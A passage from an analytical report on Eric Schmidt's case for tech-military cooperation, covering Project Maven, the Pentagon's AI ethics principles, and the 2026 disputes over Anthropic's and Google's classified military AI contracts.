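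The Bull Moose Project goes further and argues that Schmidt designed policy to enrich himself. Its lists of investments are useful, but they often show only that one event followed another. For example, Schmidt praised AFWERX, an Air Force innovation programme, in 2018, and in 2020 the programme selected Astra, a rocket company his firm had backed. The group shows no connection between the two events. It also says he chaired the AI commission only after he left the Defense Innovation Board, but the two posts overlapped.

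The Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2022) warned that America's Frontier Fund, a new investment fund led by Schmidt's close associates, could let him steer public money to favoured projects.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the AI commission for its records in 2019. A judge ordered their release that December. By May 2020 the commission had released hundreds of pages, most of which did not involve Schmidt or his businesses, according to The New York Times.

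### Did he influence the Maven contract?

The evidence that Schmidt's two roles conflicted is circumstantial. In 2016 he visited Creech Air Force Base in Nevada and watched video of a Predator drone tracking and destroying a truck. He then saw dozens of people monitoring drone feeds from around the world, and one visitor remarked that software could do most of this work better. A little more than a year later, Google won its Maven subcontract, which Bandler and colleagues put at $17 million, above the $9 million in earlier reports.

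Schmidt saw the need early and, by his own account, encouraged the Pentagon to meet it. None of this shows that he told Google about the opportunity or recommended the company, and he denies any part in its selection. Neither Bandler and colleagues nor Warren accused him of intervening, though both pointed to the timing. The board had no formal role in Maven, and Google was a subcontractor.

His defenders can also point out that the board only gave advice, named no vendor and voted in public. These are good answers to the charge that he steered a contract, but weaker answers to the broader complaint. The Pentagon did create the AI centre that the board had proposed, and advice can favour a company without naming it. Outside the board's public meetings, Schmidt and two other members with Google ties toured military sites and met officials in private sessions that no other company could attend.

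Outsiders have had little chance to check what happened inside Maven. Lawfare noted in a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the programme that Maven's budget is classified and that it has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, beginning soon after the Google controversy. The absence of evidence against Schmidt is therefore less informative than it would be if the programme's records were open.

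## Why does Schmidt want technology companies to work with the military, and what do opponents answer?

Schmidt argues that commercial software now determines military strength, that China is investing to lead in AI, and that the Pentagon is too slow to build or buy good software without help. He concludes that technology companies should supply that software, under agreed principles. His opponents can accept much of this account of the technology and the Pentagon, but they dispute what it obliges a company and its engineers to do.

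### Who makes the decisive technology

For decades the Pentagon could set its own requirements and wait, because it led the development of nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft and precision bombs. Schmidt told Congress in April 2018 that this no longer worked. Private companies now developed the technologies that gave modern weapons their greatest advantages, he wrote, and hardware was "simply the delivery system for the software". Rival countries had access to the same technology, so the advantage would go to whoever adopted it fastest, and he thought the Pentagon had plenty of good ideas but failed to adopt them.

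As chairman of the National Security Commission on AI, Schmidt went further at the Brookings Institution event in July 2020, arguing that the government needed a partnership with companies and universities, where much of the research was taking place. He rejected the model of Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Knowledge of algorithms had spread so widely, he said, that an equivalent group elsewhere would be doing the same work.

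None of this obliges a particular company to take part. The signers of the 2018 letter thought Google could refuse the business of war whatever the Pentagon needed. Their objection was partly about consent. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that people who work on general-purpose technology do not necessarily expect to end up working for a defence contractor.

Robert Work, Maven's founder, replied that refusing to help the military could also harm people. He said Google's employees were creating "a moral hazard for themselves" because the video might save 500 Americans or 500 innocent civilians from attack (Tadjdeh, *Google Versus The Pentagon*).

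This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks refusing is harmless, but it works only if Google's absence made a real difference, and the Pentagon found other contractors. Schmidt himself had guessed in 2017 that new companies closer to the military's values would do this kind of work, which makes it harder to argue that the country needed Google in particular. The availability of other contractors also makes it less likely that Google's withdrawal would prevent strikes. The employees' strongest remaining claim is that people may decline work they think is wrong even if somebody else will do it.

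### The argument from China

Schmidt told the CNAS conference in November 2017 that China's new AI strategy was to catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He compared the moment to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which led to the creation of NASA, and complained that the United States had no national strategy of its own. He expected the American lead to last about five more years.

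By 2020 Schmidt was saying that China already led in "key categories". On a visit just before the pandemic, he had been alarmed by a system that combined face recognition, payments and mobile phones, because it was both convenient for citizens and useful for state surveillance. Work, his vice chair, said the United States and China were competing over values as well as technology.

Rivalry with China is a reason to care about American AI, but it does not by itself justify any particular military use. Whether a use is right depends on whom it may harm and who can stop it. Most of the remedies Schmidt proposed in 2017 were civilian: more money for basic research, open work with universities, and visas for foreign computer scientists, including Iranians. A company could support all of these and still refuse to analyse drone video.

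Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over Google's 2026 Pentagon contract, makes a similar point in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Turner writes that the country can "beat China" without "giving in to every demand Trump makes". Schmidt's alarm about Chinese surveillance resembles the fear of domestic surveillance that later led Google employees to oppose that contract.

Work noted that Google had an AI centre in China, whose policy of "military-civil fusion" directs civilian technology to military use. If Google could accept that risk, he argued, its refusal to help its own country's military looked inconsistent. But an employee could resolve the inconsistency by asking Google to close the Chinese centre.

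The war in Ukraine gave Schmidt a stronger example. A week after Russia's full-scale invasion, he told an Air Force audience that technology companies were "actually doing the right thing. What a shock!", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on How the Pentagon Can Accelerate AI* (2022). He hoped people would now see "the consequences of inaction". Helping a country under attack is easier to justify than helping one's own country stay ahead, but that justification does not extend to everything the Pentagon might do with the same software.

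### A slow buyer and faster weapons

Schmidt's complaint about procurement is the least controversial part of his case. In his 2018 testimony, he called the Pentagon's process for setting requirements "the single greatest barrier" to rapid technological progress. Software needs constant upgrading and is usually outdated within two years, but the department budgeted for it as if it were hardware. The New York Times reported that on a visit to Qatar in 2016, Schmidt found officers spending eight hours planning refuelling flights on a whiteboard. He and Pentagon officials then worked with a software company to replace the whiteboard.

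Schmidt's visits to Ukraine convinced him that the gap was getting more dangerous. In May 2025 he said that a typical new American weapon took about 16 years, while successful companies in Ukraine reprogrammed their products every day. The Russians copied a Ukrainian innovation within six weeks, according to the transcript of the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare*. He said that a $5,000 drone could destroy a $5 million tank, and that without AI no human could plan a battle between two sides with a million drones each. He thought such battles might be so unpredictable that both sides would avoid them, but acknowledged that this might be naive.

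The next month, at a Washington exposition run by his non-profit organisation, he described the military he would build from scratch. Goldman (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* that it would have high-flying surveillance drones that "watch everything" and "immediately dispatch the bomber". He said this would make it essentially impossible to invade a country by land, and he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to American companies that build defensive drone swarms. He held investments in defence start-ups. Protesters outside chanted "No tech for genocide" during his speech.

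Schmidt's 2025 design supports one of the objections to Maven. Google employees feared in 2018 that surveillance would be connected to bombing, and his design makes them parts of one system. In 2017 he had praised Maven because it only made recommendations.

Maven's supporters came to admit its connection to the use of weapons. Work called the analysis of video "the absolute least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could have chosen, but added, "I fully agree that it might end up with us taking a shot." Schmidt told his Air Force audience in 2022 that AI would improve weapons targeting. He also said he had worked "very, very hard" to support Maven and that, as far as he could tell, it was in successful classified use "in the right ways".

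Their better defence is that accurate targeting saves lives. Work said in 2020 that anyone who wants AI to help destroy a tank should first ask how it can help avoid civilian casualties. This is a serious argument, since militaries do kill people by misidentifying them. But the outcome also depends on what a military does with faster analysis. If software halves the share of strikes that are mistaken and the military then carries out ten times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises fivefold.

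Schmidt's main safeguard is human control. At a forum of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he said that keeping a human in the loop was vital for drones and other autonomous weapons, according to Jaworek. He also warned that "compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk". In 2022 he imagined an AI system telling a ship's commander to press a button within 23 seconds or die, and asked, "Now is that human control?" These doubts apply to his own proposals, which would speed up attacks. He conceded in 2025 that drones that find and strike targets by themselves had not proved good enough in Ukraine, partly because people want to see what they are doing.

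### Did the industry agree on principles?

Schmidt had predicted in 2018 that companies would agree on principles and the Pentagon would adjust to them. In fact the Pentagon agreed on principles before the industry did. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt still chaired, recommended five for the military's use of AI:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the results.
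- **Equitable:** the department takes steps to avoid unintended bias that could harm people.
- **Traceable:** engineers can understand and audit how a system was built and how it works.
- **Reliable:** each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety and security for that use.
- **Governable:** a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people can switch it off.

The Pentagon adopted a version of these AI ethics principles in February 2020. They govern how the military builds and operates AI, but they do not rule out any type of weapon, and a lethal system could satisfy all five. Google's first AI Principles, by contrast, listed things the company would not make. Schmidt said in 2020 that ethics principles, including the Pentagon's, were typically "very broad in language" and took a lot of training to apply. His commission therefore recommended a method for putting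 them into practice that drew heavily on the work of commission member Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

In February 2025 Google removed its pledges not to build weapons or surveillance technology that violated international norms. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, a blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, justified the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision. Schmidt had long made a similar argument about competition in urging companies to help the military, though he had also expected them to set limits. Turner writes that Hassabis later insisted the principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with deleting two explicit promises.

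In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Claude had been the only model authorised for classified settings. The Pentagon said it would use AI lawfully and would accept no further limits from the company, Fortune (2026) reported. President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products for military work.

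In August, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the label as "unlawful retaliation", according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). She also wrote that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed that 90 percent of the department's classified AI workload had left the company, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

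OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar language, according to Nolan. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including Google, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Schmidt's prediction was therefore partly right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all voiced concern about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the leading firms share some language about appropriate use. But they did not agree on enforceable limits, and the Pentagon persuaded most of them to accept its own standard rather than adjusting to theirs.

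### Google's 2026 contract

Google amended an existing contract on 27 April 2026 to give the Pentagon access to its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement covers "any lawful government purpose", but states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this restriction does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use the government wanted.

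More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had already signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The number of signers later grew to about 1,000. They objected mainly because classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google cannot see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. The employees warned that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google could have demanded stricter terms, but it would have had little chance of discovering a breach without some form of inspection.

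During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon answered that commercial companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in wartime or in preparation for war. This argument has some force in a democracy, because voters can remove a government but not Google's management. It would have more force if Congress had written the rules for military AI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) judged that Congress was far from passing any limits. Legal experts told Nolan that the government may lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance.

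Google said it was "proud" to support national security alongside other companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). But in February it had left a Pentagon drone-swarm programme. The Next Web reported that Google officially cited a lack of resources, but that records showed the decision followed an internal ethics review.

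The protest did not stop the contract. It had about a quarter as many signers as the 2018 letter, and far more money was at stake. The Pentagon's 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. Laura Nolan said layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that workers had used to organise. Google could also see the consequences Anthropic had faced for refusing.

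Some employees left instead. Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June over the company's military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed the letter, stepped down in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left because of current military work rather than fears of an AI apocalypse.

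Schmidt does not appear to have commented publicly on Google's 2025 policy change, the 2026 contract or the employees' letter.

### Maven after Google

Palantir, a data-analysis company with long experience in military and intelligence work, took over Maven after Google left. The programme grew from a tool for sorting drone video into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and helps commanders select targets. By September 2026, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other military data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

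Maven played a large part in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, almost seven years after Google's contract ended. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

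The war supports the employees' warning that analysis would be hard to separate from targeting, but it does not show that Google's early work contributed to the deaths in Minab. It is unclear whether AI caused them, since human analysts also rely on old intelligence. If the officials' account is right, the human check that Schmidt counted on in 2017 failed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.
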